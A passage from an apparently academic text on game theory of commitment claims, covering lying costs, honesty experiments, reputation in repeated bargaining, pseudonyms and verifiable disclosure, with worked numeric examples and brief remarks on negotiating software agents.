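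A lying cost also undermines the babbling equilibrium. Flexible speakers won't lie to a listener who ignores the claim, so any claim he did hear would come from a bound speaker, and he should not ignore it. Babbling survives only if bound speakers also keep quiet because they expect disbelief. Even then, a listener who unexpectedly heard the claim would have good reason to believe it, because a bound speaker would gain from any chance of being believed, while a flexible one would gain only if the chance were above *c*/4.

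### When only some speakers mind

People differ in how much lying bothers them. Suppose some flexible speakers never lie and the rest lie without discomfort. The liars will make the claim whenever it has any chance of working. At a prior of 0.2, the listener can yield every time only if fewer than one in sixteen flexible speakers are liars. At a prior of 0.5, fewer than one in four must be liars.

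Below those shares, the claim does not change what the listener does. If the prior is 0.2, 90 percent of flexible speakers are honest, and everyone else makes the claim, the listener's belief that the speaker is committed rises to 0.71, but he still holds.

Both calculations are cases of one rule. If flexible speakers are ranked by how much they mind lying, then at a prior of 0.2 the listener yields with probability *c*/4, where *c* is now the lying cost of the speaker one sixteenth of the way up from the bottom. If that speaker doesn't mind lying, the listener never yields, however much the speakers above him mind it. Evidence that most people are honest is therefore not enough to make a bare claim credible. The listener needs to know about the least honest few percent, or start with a fairly high prior.

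### Inflated language

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) studies a speaker who privately knows a value on a scale. His dislike of lying grows at an increasing rate as his claim moves further from the truth. In equilibrium, nearly every speaker exaggerates, and the listener expects this and discounts what he hears.

Suppose the contractor who wanted three days more than his job needed also suffers a loss from exaggerating, equal to the square of the exaggeration in days and on the same scale as his loss from a wrong deadline. In Kartik's equilibrium, a contractor who needs 20 days says 23, and the client subtracts three and sets a deadline of 20. Because this is three days short of what he wants, extending the deadline would reduce his loss at a rate of 6 per day. But exaggerating further would increase his loss from lying at the same rate, so he stops at 23. Without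 the loss from lying, he would say 26 to get the 23 days he wants. His exaggeration gains him nothing, but if he said 20, the client would give him 17.

Exact figures can now be informative, whereas speakers who didn't mind lying could convey only "short", "medium" and "long". Near the top of the scale, however, exact figures stop being informative. No contractor can claim more than 60 days, so with these numbers everyone who needs more than about 56 says 60, and the client can only set a deadline of about 58. Kartik proves that if speakers prefer to tell the truth when nothing else is at stake, some such pooling remains however strongly they dislike lying. If the scale had no upper limit, full revelation would be possible with even a slight dislike of lying, because a contractor could always claim more days than those who need less time.

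"I cannot move at all" is the strongest claim available, so a speaker who is truly bound can say nothing stronger than one who is nearly bound. In the standoff, a lying cost above 4 separates the types perfectly, but only because there are just two types and the lie between them is big. A negotiator who could come down by another half a percent tells a much smaller lie when he says he cannot move, and it may hardly trouble him. So even among scrupulous people, some of those who say "not a penny less" could accept slightly less.

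de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) found that Kartik's model fitted their data best in an experiment where speakers could send costless messages, spend money to add weight to them, or do both. Speakers preferred the free messages. As the interests of speaker and listener moved apart, however, free messages tended to stop working, and speakers with high types began to spend money. A standoff is near that end of the range.

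### How much people mind

Attempts to measure how much people dislike lying usually start from Uri Gneezy's 2005 experiment on deception. The first player knew what two options would pay each player and told the second player which one would earn the second player more. The second player, who knew nothing about the payoffs, then chose, and followed the advice about 80 percent of the time. Gneezy also had people choose between the same options directly, with an 80 percent chance that their choice took effect, to see how many would take the money if they didn't have to lie for it. *Deception* (Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg, 2013) gives the results.

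| Speaker's gain | Listener's loss | Lied | Took the money when no lie was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 91% |

About half of those willing to take the money were apparently unwilling to lie for it. That is a lot of honesty, but far less than a bare claim requires. In the standoff, a successful lie moves 4 points from the listener to the speaker, so the closest comparison is with the cases where gain and loss are equal. If flexible speakers lied at the rates seen in those cases, a claim would raise the listener's belief from 0.2 to 0.41 at most. The listener should yield only if the prior is above 0.59 at the lower lying rate, or above 0.68 at the higher one.

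The people who lied less when the other player stood to lose $10 may have been thinking of the harm. Battigalli and colleagues explain the pattern by guilt, which they model as

own payoff − *g* × (what the listener expected − what the listener got),

where the second term counts only if the listener got less than he expected and *g* measures how prone the speaker is to guilt.

In the standoff, the claim carries some weight if speakers have a modest dislike of saying false things, but none if they only feel modest guilt about the harm their lies do. At a prior of 0.2, a listener expects 4 before any talk and gets 1 if he yields, so the speaker feels guilt of 3*g* if a lie succeeds and none if it fails. If the listener yields with probability *y*, the speaker's expected gain from lying is *y*(4 − 3*g*), which is positive at any *y* above zero when *g* is below 4/3. If every flexible speaker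 is like this, all of them will lie as soon as the listener shows any willingness to yield, and pooling returns.

Battigalli and colleagues accept that many people dislike lying even when everybody would gain by it. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2019), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined data from 90 studies and concluded that people lie surprisingly little. In a typical task, a subject rolls a die in private and is paid according to the number he reports. Abeler and colleagues also ran new experiments to distinguish between many possible explanations, and found most support for a wish to be honest combined with a wish to be seen as honest. Economists now treat the dislike of lying as settled enough to build on. For example, *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026) presents reporting rules for workers that exploit this dislike, while allowing for workers who don't mind lying.

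### Keeping one's word

In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) separated the two motives for promises. His 192 subjects chatted in pairs before learning which of them would divide some money. The decider could keep 14 euros, or take 10 and give the other a five-in-six chance of 12. Most had promised to be generous. Vanberg then secretly gave half of the deciders a new partner and showed them what somebody else had promised that partner.

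The new partners didn't know of the switch, so they expected about as much as the old ones. If deciders cared only about disappointing people, they would have treated both alike. But 73 percent kept a promise they had made themselves, while only 54 percent were generous to a new partner whom someone else had made a promise to. That is about the same as the 52 percent among deciders who had made no promise and stayed with the same partner. Vanberg concluded that people want to keep their word for its own sake.

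Such a preference could do more in a standoff than a dislike of lying, because it affects the last move. If a flexible speaker says "I will hold" and would then lose more than 1 point by backing down, he would rather collide than yield, so his words have bound him. But if everybody says "I will hold" and the prior is 0.2, three quarters of the flexible speakers would have to be bound in this way before the listener should yield. In Vanberg's experiment, about one person in five decided differently because the promise was their own.

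It is also unclear whether the finding extends to threats. Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa (2020), in *Promises and Partner-Switch*, argue that Vanberg's subjects, who usually exchanged promises, had made informal agreements, and that a one-sided promise may work differently. "I will hold" is one-sided and also unwelcome to the listener. Ellingsen and Johannesson's subjects mostly kept their promises but not their threats, which is another reason for caution.

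### Bluffing as fair play

A person who reports a die roll honestly may still lie readily about the lowest price he would accept. Battigalli and colleagues describe how the poker player Phil Hellmuth won a hand without showing his cards. When another player guessed what he had held, Hellmuth named two different cards. He later wrote that he never lies outside poker, but that this kind of lie is part of bluffing. Battigalli and colleagues think he felt no remorse because his opponent expected him to lie and so was not let down. They suggest that the same reasoning partly explains routine lies in used-car sales and in politicians' promises.

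If that is right, aversion to lying is weakest where it is most needed. Negotiators who expect bluffing discount what they hear, so nobody feels guilty about bluffing and it continues. Honesty might sustain itself in the same way in a trade where people took one another's statements about their limits seriously, and a listener would have to know which kind of trade he was in.

Laboratory bargaining looks more like the poker table. In *Who cares when Value (Mis)reporting may be found out?*, Di Cagno, Güth and colleagues (2024) had sellers state the value of a company to a buyer, who then made a single offer. Only 14.5 percent of the statements were true. Two thirds of sellers exaggerated, even though they knew the buyer might learn the real value before making an offer. Some of the others understated the value, perhaps to make a sale more likely. Sellers decided whether to accept a price mainly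 by whether it gave them a profit, and Di Cagno and colleagues conclude that moral concerns mattered little. If flexible speakers in the standoff lied as often as these sellers exaggerated, a claim would change the listener's decision only if his prior were between 0.73 and 0.8. Above that range, he yields even without the claim.

The buyers were less skeptical than they should have been. Those who had not learned the true value still based their offers on the stated value.

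Some people still avoid lying when they bargain. *Can Communication Solve the Holdout Problem* reports an experiment on a simplified holdout problem, in which an owner can block a larger project by asking too high a price. More people acted on their true valuation when doing otherwise would have forced them to lie to another participant. The setting reduced the social distance between subjects, and the study suggests that people may object specifically to lying to someone they can identify. If so, experiments that use anonymous messages or private die rolls are a poor guide to what negotiators will say face to face.

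### Misleading without lying

A speaker who dislikes lying can also mislead with a true statement. "I don't see how I could go lower" sounds much like "I cannot go lower", but a flexible speaker can say it truthfully if he has not looked very hard for a way. A sales agent can truthfully say "I have no authority to go below $900" when he could get that authority with one telephone call. Somebody who minds only literal falsehood can say such things without discomfort, so the pooling argument applies to them in full.

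In *Truth and Deception*, Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) build on a distinction by Joel Sobel and give the speaker two costs. One grows with the gap between his words and what the language prescribes, the other with the gap between what the listener ends up believing and what the speaker knows. A speaker can incur either cost without the other. The contractor who says 23 and means 20 states something false but misleads nobody, because the client believes 20. If he said 20, he would be telling the truth, but the client would believe 17.

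In their model, ordinary language fits the facts imperfectly. A stronger dislike of saying literally untrue things reduces exaggeration, but it also makes speakers stick to wording that fits badly, so listeners learn less. A stronger dislike of deceiving has the opposite effects. In the standoff, only a dislike of deceiving would discourage the sales agent.

Rules about honesty differ on this point too. Bertomeu and Cheynel note that American perjury law can depend on whether a statement is literally false, while consumer-protection law also covers statements that mislead by omission. *PieArena* (2026), a test of language models in negotiation, classifies invented approvals and false statements about one's own limits as lies rather than bluffing, but only when the speaker presents them as concrete facts. "I don't see how I could go lower" would probably not count as a lie.

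A listener can respond by asking the speaker for a plain "I cannot". Suppose lying costs every flexible speaker more than 4 and hedging costs nothing. Bound speakers can then say "I cannot" and win, while flexible ones can only hedge, which reveals that they are flexible. Some bound speakers may also hedge, for instance an agent who is not quite sure that his client won't relent. But even if half of them did, a hedge would lower the listener's belief that the speaker is bound from 0.2 to 0.11, and he should hold. If speakers lie freely, asking achieves nothing, because the flexible ones will also say "I cannot".

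## Reputation for truthful claims over repeated dealings

A speaker who doesn't mind lying may still tell the truth if he expects to need the listener's trust again. A listener who finds that he conceded to a false claim can refuse to believe the next one, even though he can't take back the concession. The speaker therefore wants a record of saying "I am bound" only when it is true, which is different from the reputation for obstinacy that a bargainer builds within a single dispute.

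### The price of one lie

Suppose the two sides play the standoff example repeatedly. In each round the speaker has a 0.2 chance of being bound, independent of earlier rounds, and only he knows whether he is. The listener believes every claim that the speaker is bound until he catches him in a lie, and ignores all such claims afterward. Assume for now that the listener discovers every lie as soon as the round ends.

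While the listener believes him, an honest speaker gets 5 when bound and 1 when flexible, an average of 1.8. Once the listener ignores him, he gets 0 when bound and still 1 when flexible, an average of 0.8. Losing credibility therefore lowers his average payoff by 1 point a round. A flexible speaker who lies successfully gets 5 instead of 1, a gain of 4.

The speaker's discount factor *δ* is the weight he gives to a point in the next round compared with a point now. He values the lost credibility at *δ* + *δ*² + *δ*³ + …, which adds up to *δ*/(1 − *δ*), so he does better to stay honest if

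4 ≤ *δ*/(1 − *δ*), that is, when *δ* ≥ 0.8.

(This equals the yield threshold only by coincidence.) If the speaker doesn't mind waiting, *δ* is the chance of another round. The speaker then does at least as well by being honest as by lying, provided the chance that the relationship ends after any given round is at most one in five.

The listener also gains a little from this arrangement, averaging 4.2 a round when he can believe the speaker and 4 when he can't. A speaker who is rarely bound gains less from keeping his credibility. If his chance of being bound were 0.02 a round, losing credibility would lower his average payoff by only 0.1 a round, and he would need a discount factor of about 0.98 to stay honest. Repetition doesn't guarantee trust, because babbling in every round is still an equilibrium.

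### A successful bluff leaves no evidence

The assumption that every lie is discovered is strong. When the listener yields, both types of speaker hold, so the listener cannot tell from the round whether the claim was true.

If a lie comes to light only one time in four, the expected loss falls to a quarter. The speaker then stays honest only if *δ*/(1 − *δ*) is at least 16, which requires a discount factor of at least 16/17, or about 0.94. The chance that the relationship ends after each round can be no more than one in 17.

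Some lies are discovered only later. A buyer who swore that his budget was fixed may have told a colleague otherwise, and the colleague may later go to work for the seller. Late discovery deters lying much less than prompt discovery, because a speaker who has lied and knows he will be exposed has no reason to be honest until then. With a discount factor of 0.9 and certain exposure, he stays honest if the listener would go on believing him for one round after a lie, but lies if the listener would believe him for two.

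The speaker's later behavior may also reveal that his claim was false, but only if the restriction he claimed should have lasted. If a union leader says in March that he "cannot" accept 3 percent and then accepts it in April, others have reason to doubt his original claim. In the repeated standoff, his circumstances change every round, so he could say that the restriction was real but no longer applies.

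A listener can also test claims by occasionally holding after one. He loses a point whenever the claim is true, and he exposes only a liar who would rather back down than collide. Suppose the listener tests one claim in four and the speaker's discount factor is 16/17. A flexible speaker who has lied and faces a test gets 1 by yielding and 0 by colliding, but yielding exposes him. His credibility is worth 12 points to him, so he collides. Lying then brings him 3.75 on average and never damages his record, while admitting that he is flexible brings 1. His patience was supposed to keep him honest, but it makes him willing to collide to protect his reputation. Tests deter such a speaker only if the listener holds after at least four claims in five, and at that rate even a true claim is hardly worth making.

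The frequency of claims is harder to fake. Fewer than three honest speakers in a thousand would claim to be bound in ten or more of twenty rounds. A listener who never learns whether any single claim was true can therefore still limit how many he believes. Suppose he believes the speaker's first claim and none after it. A flexible speaker gains 4 if he uses that claim now and 5 if he saves it for a round in which he is bound, because he would otherwise collide in that round. Allowing for the wait, saving it is worth *δ*/(1 − 0.8*δ) to him, which is at least 4 if his discount factor *δ* is 20/21 (about 0.95) or more. A patient speaker thus makes his one claim truthfully, although nobody can check it. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Kivinen and Kuzmics, 2025) mentions a more general model by Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos in which the public sees only the history of messages, and that history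 alone can sustain some honest communication.

### Building credibility and spending it

So far the listener has known what the speaker wants, but in Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) the listener is unsure of the speaker's motives. The speaker earns trust by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, which Sobel uses to explain why people enter long-term arrangements without binding contracts. But a speaker with hostile motives can earn trust in the same way, and Sobel also works out when that speaker benefits from exploiting it.

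Suppose the standoff is played for two rounds, 95 percent of speakers never lie, the rest are opportunists who lie whenever it pays, and lies come to light between the rounds. In the last round the opportunists have no later round to consider, so the flexible ones lie. The listener yields anyway, because fewer than one flexible speaker in sixteen is lying. An opportunist with a clean record therefore gets 5 in that round whether he is bound or not, compared with an average of 0.8 if the listener has already caught him. A clean record is worth more to him than to an honest speaker, because he intends to use it to lie. A lie in the first round would gain him 4 but lose him 4.2 in the second, so with a discount factor above about 0.95 he tells the truth in the first round and lies in the second if he is flexible.

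The temptation to lie also depends on the stakes. With a discount factor of 0.9 and prompt exposure, credibility in the repeated standoff is worth 9 points. If every payoff tripled for a single round, a lie in that round would gain 12 points, more than the credibility is worth. A long record of truthful claims about small matters is therefore weak evidence about a claim made when much more is at stake. Steadily growing stakes encourage honesty, because a lie now puts larger future gains at risk. If payoffs grow by 20 percent a round, a speaker with a discount factor of 0.7 behaves like one with a factor of 0.84 and constant payoffs, and stays honest. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) studies this kind of gradualism in repeated cheap talk.

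### Honest states and honest leaders

Political scientists long attributed the credibility of threats to a reputation for resolve, which a state earns by fighting when challenged. In the repeated standoff, a speaker needs much less patience to maintain this reputation than one for honesty. Suppose the speaker holds in every round, and listeners yield until the first time he backs down. If a listener tests a flexible speaker, he gets 1 now and an average of 0.8 in each later round by yielding, or 0 now and 5 in each later round by colliding. He prefers to collide at any discount factor above about 0.19. But then his claims don't help the listener predict what he will do, since he holds whether or not anything binds him, and the listener gets 1 a round instead of 4.2.

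In *The Might of the Pen*, Sartori (2002) bases her theory of diplomacy on honesty. She treats diplomatic statements as cheap talk in an infinitely repeated game, where similar states find themselves in different situations over time. A reputation for honesty lets a state communicate, so a state caught bluffing finds it harder to communicate and to get what it wants in the near future.

Even a temporary loss of credibility can deter lying. In the standoff, with a discount factor of 0.9 and certain exposure, a liar who is disbelieved for six rounds loses 4.2 points, slightly more than he gained from the lie. Over five rounds he would lose only 3.7 points, too few to deter him.

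A reputation for honesty can belong to a country or to its leader, and *Honest Threats* (Guisinger and Smith, 2002) compares the two cases. If it belongs to the leader, citizens have a reason to remove a leader whom others have caught bluffing, because a successor starts with a clean record. Guisinger and Smith conclude that diplomacy works better when leaders are accountable at home. Copies of one AI model raise a similar question about whether a reputation belongs to the model or to the individual copy.

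In the standoff example, the threat of removal can keep a leader honest when damage to the country's record would not. Suppose a leader has a 0.7 chance of still being in office in the next round and cares only about what he achieves in office, so his discount factor is 0.7. If lying damages only the country's record, he lies, because 0.7 is below the 0.8 that honesty requires and much of the damage falls on his successors. If citizens remove him for lying, he loses the whole 1.8 points a round instead of 1. Honesty is then better for him at any discount factor above 4/5.8, or about 0.69, so his 0.7 is just enough. The argument requires citizens to find out that he bluffed and to care more about their country's credibility than about what the bluff won for them.

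### Why not forgive the liar?

Ignoring a liar also hurts the listener. In the repeated standoff, the speaker loses 1 point a round and the listener loses 0.2, so both would gain by agreeing to forget the lie and start again. If the speaker expects that agreement, he has no reason to avoid lying.

Kivinen and Kuzmics consider an expert who repeatedly advises the same decision-maker on new questions, such as a permanent official advising a minister who cannot dismiss her. The proverb "Fool me once, shame on you; fool me twice, shame on me" recommends believing the expert until her first lie and never again. Kivinen and Kuzmics point out that parents who quote such proverbs to their children don't really want to carry out the threat never to believe them again.

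They therefore look for weakly renegotiation-proof arrangements, in which the players never reach a point where both would rather switch to another part of the same plan. They prove that if the decision-maker has a different best action for each state of the world, and the two sides' interests conflict at all, no such arrangement gives him nearly as much as he would get if the other side were fully honest and he acted only in his own interest, so he has to share the gains.

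In the simplest example, an official always wants the minister to approve a project, but approval is right in only one case in three. The minister gets 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. He averages 2/3 without advice and would average 1 if the official were always honest and he always followed her advice. In an efficient renegotiation-proof arrangement, his average can approach but not exceed 5/6. It comes close to 5/6 when the official tells the truth and the minister approves about a quarter of the projects she admits are bad.

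The standoff meets the same conditions if we take the speaker's last move as fixed. For very patient players, the same method implies that the listener must yield to slightly more than one in 22 speakers who admit that they could back down. The listener's average gain from talk falls from 0.2 to about 0.05 a round. After a lie, the speaker goes on telling the truth, but for a while the listener yields to only a little over a quarter of his claims. The listener loses nothing by punishing the speaker this way, so he has no reason to stop early.

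Another reply to the objection is that a listener who has come to expect lies loses nothing by ignoring them except the chance to restore trust. If the speaker meets a different listener each time, no single listener can restore it, because the speaker's honesty depends on how later listeners will treat him. A trade in which everybody hears about a lie may therefore punish it more reliably than a couple of old partners would. Kivinen and Kuzmics's compromise also doesn't solve the problem of the untested bluff, because they assume that both players learn the truth after each round, and in the standoff a listener who has yielded usually doesn't.

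### Speakers who can change their names

A liar can also escape punishment by returning under a new identity. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. After the group found her out, she joined others with new stories, and in the last known one she claimed to be dying of AIDS.

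In their model, a large population meets in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. Everybody can look up the history attached to a name. If names are permanent, players can cooperate with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous round, and cooperation is nearly complete. If new names are free, a player can defect and return as a newcomer.

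Newcomers must therefore "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players who sometimes defect against them, which makes starting again as a newcomer unattractive. If a tenth of the players are replaced each round, established players have to defect in somewhat under 60 percent of their meetings with newcomers, and the average payoff falls from 1 to about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does significantly better in a large population whose members occasionally make mistakes. A rule under which everybody stops cooperating after a single defection would do better in theory, but one mistake or one troublemaker would end cooperation for everyone.

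In the repeated standoff with a discount factor of 0.9, listeners would have to ignore every newcomer's claims for six rounds, the same period of disbelief that deters a liar who keeps his name. Most of these newcomers may be honest, and those who really cannot back down will collide. The claim "I cannot back down" from an unknown name therefore has little effect, even where people generally tell the truth.

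Charging an entry fee for each name spares newcomers this treatment, but a fee high enough to stop rich players from buying a new name after every misdeed will keep poor players out. Friedman and Resnick prefer names that a person can get only once for each community. An intermediary certifies that the applicant has not had one before, while encryption hides from the intermediary which name the person receives. They compare this to signing the outside of a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, so the signature copies onto a letter the signer never sees. Anyone who uses such a name has made a real commitment to let their record follow them, and can prove it. *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology* (Makridis, 2026) examines a similar remedy for online abuse.

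### Do bluffers lose credibility in practice?

The evidence from international politics is disputed. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain studied American crises since the Second World War and found that the success of American threats did not depend on whether the United States had followed through on earlier ones. War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth?* challenges her study. Other researchers, including Crescenzi (2007), have found that reputation from one dispute does affect later ones, though mostly those with some link to the first.

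Pfundstein Chamberlain's result counts against the simple idea that every broken threat weakens the next, but it tests the honesty models less directly. States choose when to threaten. If a government whose word is in doubt threatens only when it expects to succeed, its threats may succeed as often as anyone else's. A government with a good reputation may get acceptable offers before a crisis begins, and those cases would not appear among the crises counted. The historical record also contains few successful bluffs that anyone has recognized as such, and a state that doesn't follow through may have lacked resolve, or its circumstances may have changed, rather than having lied.

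In *Whatever you say, your reputation precedes you*, Bracht and Feltovich used a trust game, in which an investor decides whether to hand over money and an allocator can then keep all the proceeds. Letting investors see what the allocator had done in the previous round increased cooperation substantially, while messages from the allocator had little effect. These investors had an accurate record of past behavior, as did the listeners who could catch a lie in Duffy and Feltovich's 2006 experiment, but a negotiator who has just yielded to a bluff has no such record.

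## When real commitments can be proved

Schelling's driver can prove his commitment by letting the other driver try the lever, so the other driver doesn't have to trust his word. Because such proof is sometimes possible, a listener who hears "I cannot back down" may wonder why the speaker doesn't prove it, even when the speaker has only words to offer.

### Why missing proof counts as an admission

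Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked what buyers should think of a seller who could prove the quality of his goods but doesn't. In one example, a box holds anything from 0 to 100 apples, and only the seller knows how many. He can label the box with the true number or leave it unlabeled, but he cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples afterward and enforce a guarantee.

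A seller with a full box of 100 apples will label it, since an unsure buyer would pay for fewer. Buyers can then infer that an unlabeled box holds at most 99, so a seller with 99 will label his too. The same reasoning applies to 98, 97 and so on, until buyers assume that an unlabeled box is empty. Economists call this unraveling. Vague labels don't help either. Buyers will read "at least six apples" as exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven".

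Milgrom (1981) reached the same result in *Good News and Bad News* for a salesman who can withhold facts about his product but cannot misstate them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is very unfavorable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman does best to disclose everything. The model also has a Nash equilibrium in which the buyer ignores whatever the salesman reports. Milgrom dismisses it because a buyer who has seen proof that bears on his decision would not ignore it. Such babbling is therefore much harder to sustain with proof than with cheap talk.

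In the standoff example, suppose the prior is 0.2 and every bound speaker can prove at no cost that he is bound. All of them will, because they get 5 if they prove it and 0 if they collide. So a speaker who only says "I cannot back down" must be flexible, and the listener's belief that he is bound falls from 0.2 to zero. Grossman likewise treats a claim without a guarantee as equivalent to saying nothing.

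### Which type needs the proof

Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014), in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, worked out more generally when the chance to prove things leads everyone to reveal everything. In their terms, one type wants to masquerade as another if it would gain by being mistaken for the other. A listener who receives a vague message should assume it came from a worst-case type, a possible sender that none of the other possible senders wants to masquerade as. Nobody then gains by being vague.

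A worst-case type always exists if the types' wishes to masquerade as one another never form a cycle. In that case, full revelation is possible exactly when each type can send a message that no type wanting to masquerade as it could send. Most earlier work, including a 1990 paper by Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura, relied on the simpler condition that every type wants to appear as high as possible on some scale. In one of that paper's examples, competing firms choose how much to produce, and each wants its rivals to think its costs are low.

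In every version of the standoff so far, a speaker who the listener thinks is flexible gets 0 if he is actually bound and 1 if he is flexible. Being thought bound is worth the same to both types, and its value depends on how the listener responds.

| Payoff from being thought bound | Who wants to masquerade | What full revelation requires |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 (5 if the listener yields) | Flexible speakers | Proof from bound speakers |
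| From 0 to 1 (0.5 in the first version where the listener leaves) | Nobody | Words alone |
| Below 0 (−1 if leaving hurts the speaker more than a collision) | Bound speakers | Proof from flexible speakers |

The payoff cannot be above 1 and below 0 at once, so there is never a cycle. In the last row, the listener should assume that a speaker without proof is bound, and a flexible speaker has to prove that he can back down.

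Hagenbach and colleagues describe another setting where cycles can arise, in which an adviser may secretly favor either of two policies and may have evidence for either. An adviser who favors policy A but has evidence for B wants to seem to have evidence for A, and one who favors B but has evidence for A wants to seem to have evidence for B. If the adviser shows nothing, the listener doesn't know in which direction to be skeptical. *Communication with Evidence in the Lab*, by Hagenbach and Perez-Richet, reports experiments in which listeners did better in games without cycles and speakers did better in games with them.

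### When only some bound speakers have proof

Now suppose the prior is 0.9. If nobody can prove anything, the listener yields to everyone, and every speaker gets 5. Then suppose 80 percent of bound speakers become able to prove that they are bound, and do so. Out of 100 speakers, 72 show proof, 18 are bound but cannot prove it, and 10 are flexible. The probability that a speaker without proof is bound is 18/28, or 0.643. This is below the yield threshold of 0.8, so the listener holds against speakers without proof, and the 18 who are bound end up in collisions.

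If *s* is the share of bound speakers with proof, the listener's belief about a speaker without it is

0.9(1 − *s*) / (0.9(1 − *s*) + 0.1).

| Bound speakers with proof | Belief that a speaker without it is bound | Listener's response to words alone | Encounters that end in collision | Listener's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | Yields | 0% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.82 | Yields | 0% | 1.00 |
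| 60% | 0.78 | Holds | 36% | 1.04 |
| 80% | 0.64 | Holds | 18% | 1.22 |
| 100% | 0.00 | Holds | 0% | 1.40 |

Costless claims no longer persuade the listener once more than five in nine bound speakers have proof. The damage is greatest just past that point and shrinks as proof spreads further. Speakers with proof get no more than the 5 they would have had if proof did not exist, so only the listener gains.

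These figures assume that speakers with proof show it. In another equilibrium, none of them shows it and the listener still yields to everyone. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) identifies conditions under which a speaker can do as well in equilibrium as if he had committed himself in advance to the best possible rule for revealing information. The equilibrium without proof achieves this here, since every speaker gets 5. But it is fragile, because if proof is free to show and there is any chance that the listener would hold against words alone, a bound speaker does better by showing proof. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) also finds, for a wide class of games, that a party able to disclose evidence may be worse off in some equilibria than if it could not.

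Proof does no such harm when the prior is low, because claims alone had no effect to begin with. With a prior of 0.2, giving proof to 80 percent of bound speakers reduces collisions from 20 percent of encounters to 4 percent and leaves nobody worse off.

The exception is where a dislike of lying had already given words some weight. Suppose flexible speakers are ranked from least to most scrupulous. At a prior of 0.2, the weight of words depended on how much the speaker one sixteenth of the way up the ranking minded lying. Once 80 percent of bound speakers show proof, only 4 in every 84 remaining speakers are bound, and by the same calculation the weight depends on the speaker one eightieth of the way up. That speaker is likely to mind lying less, so the listener yields to words less often.

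### Where unraveling stops

The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unraveling can stop partway if listeners don't know whether a speaker has any evidence to show. Suppose one apple seller in five has no means of labeling his boxes, and every number of apples is equally likely. Buyers then value an unlabeled box at about 31 apples. Sellers with more than that label their boxes if they can. Those with fewer leave them unlabeled, and buyers can't tell them from sellers who have no means of labeling. The calculation for the standoff depends on the same uncertainty, but there the listener must either hold or yield and can't choose a figure in between.

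Milgrom points out that his result assumes the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". This assumption is demanding for commitments. Schelling's house buyer can show the seller his enforceable bet, but the bet binds him only if no second agreement releases him from it, and he can hardly prove that none exists. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favorable ones. By the same logic, a negotiator with long instructions would show the clause that binds him and leave out the one that allows exceptions.

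Proving a commitment can also lower the speaker's payoff. Suppose every bound speaker can prove that he is bound, but loses 2 points by doing so. At a prior of 0.2, bound speakers give proof, because getting 3 points is better than a collision. At a prior of 0.9, the result depends on what the listener expects. If he doesn't expect proof, nobody gives it and every speaker gets 5. If he takes missing proof to mean that the speaker isn't bound, bound speakers have to give up 2 points for a concession they could otherwise have had without proof.

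The argument also fails if listeners don't draw the inference. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a simple laboratory game. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information, and many receivers were not skeptical enough about what was withheld unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' expectations about receivers were accurate on average, so withholding was often sensible because receivers were too trusting.

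In the standoff where the prior is 0.9 and 80 percent of bound speakers have proof, a listener who overlooks the missing proof still puts the probability that the speaker is bound at 0.9, so he yields. He gets 1, although holding would earn him 1.79 on average. But his mistake saves bound speakers without proof from a collision.

### Proof that gives away other secrets

Sometimes a speaker can prove that he will stand firm only by revealing something else that the listener could use against him. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which one country offers another a division of disputed territory, and war follows if the second refuses. The second country's army may be strong or weak. The country also has a weak point in one of two places, and the first country would attack it if it knew which. Inspectors who came to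 assess the army would find the weak point too.

A strong country may therefore refuse inspection even though proof of its strength would get it a better offer. If the first country thinks the second is probably weak, it offers too little, and war breaks out whenever the second is strong. Unraveling fails here even though both sides know that the evidence exists and showing it costs nothing in itself.

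DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by making disclosure conditional. Each side hands its decisions to a device, such as a computer program, that can examine the other side's device before acting. Each device reveals its owner's private information and carries out the agreed plan only if the other device is the agreed one. Otherwise it keeps the information secret and punishes the other side. In the example, the second country could admit inspectors only if the first country's device were bound to leave the weak point alone.

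DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can sustain in equilibrium any feasible outcome that gives each player, whatever its type, at least as much as it could expect if the others punished it, including every efficient outcome that meets this condition. In a similar 2013 model by Françoise Forges, players could make conditional commitments but could not prove their private information, so an agreement also had to give nobody a reason to misreport it. DiGiovanni and Clifton also write programs that come close to these equilibria without getting stuck in a loop where each player will disclose only if the other does.

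In the standoff, the theorem means that such devices could prevent every collision. A flexible speaker and the listener could agree that both will yield, and get 3 each. But an agreement that gives either of them 5 and the other 1 also meets the conditions, so the theorem doesn't determine who gives way.

The devices must also be real commitments that the other side can inspect. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their result as an upper bound on what very transparent agents could achieve, and say that current systems lack the abilities this requires. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues that requiring agents to reveal their source code may be impractical. This leaves open whether software agents can prove their commitments by other technical means.

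### Commitments made in order to be shown

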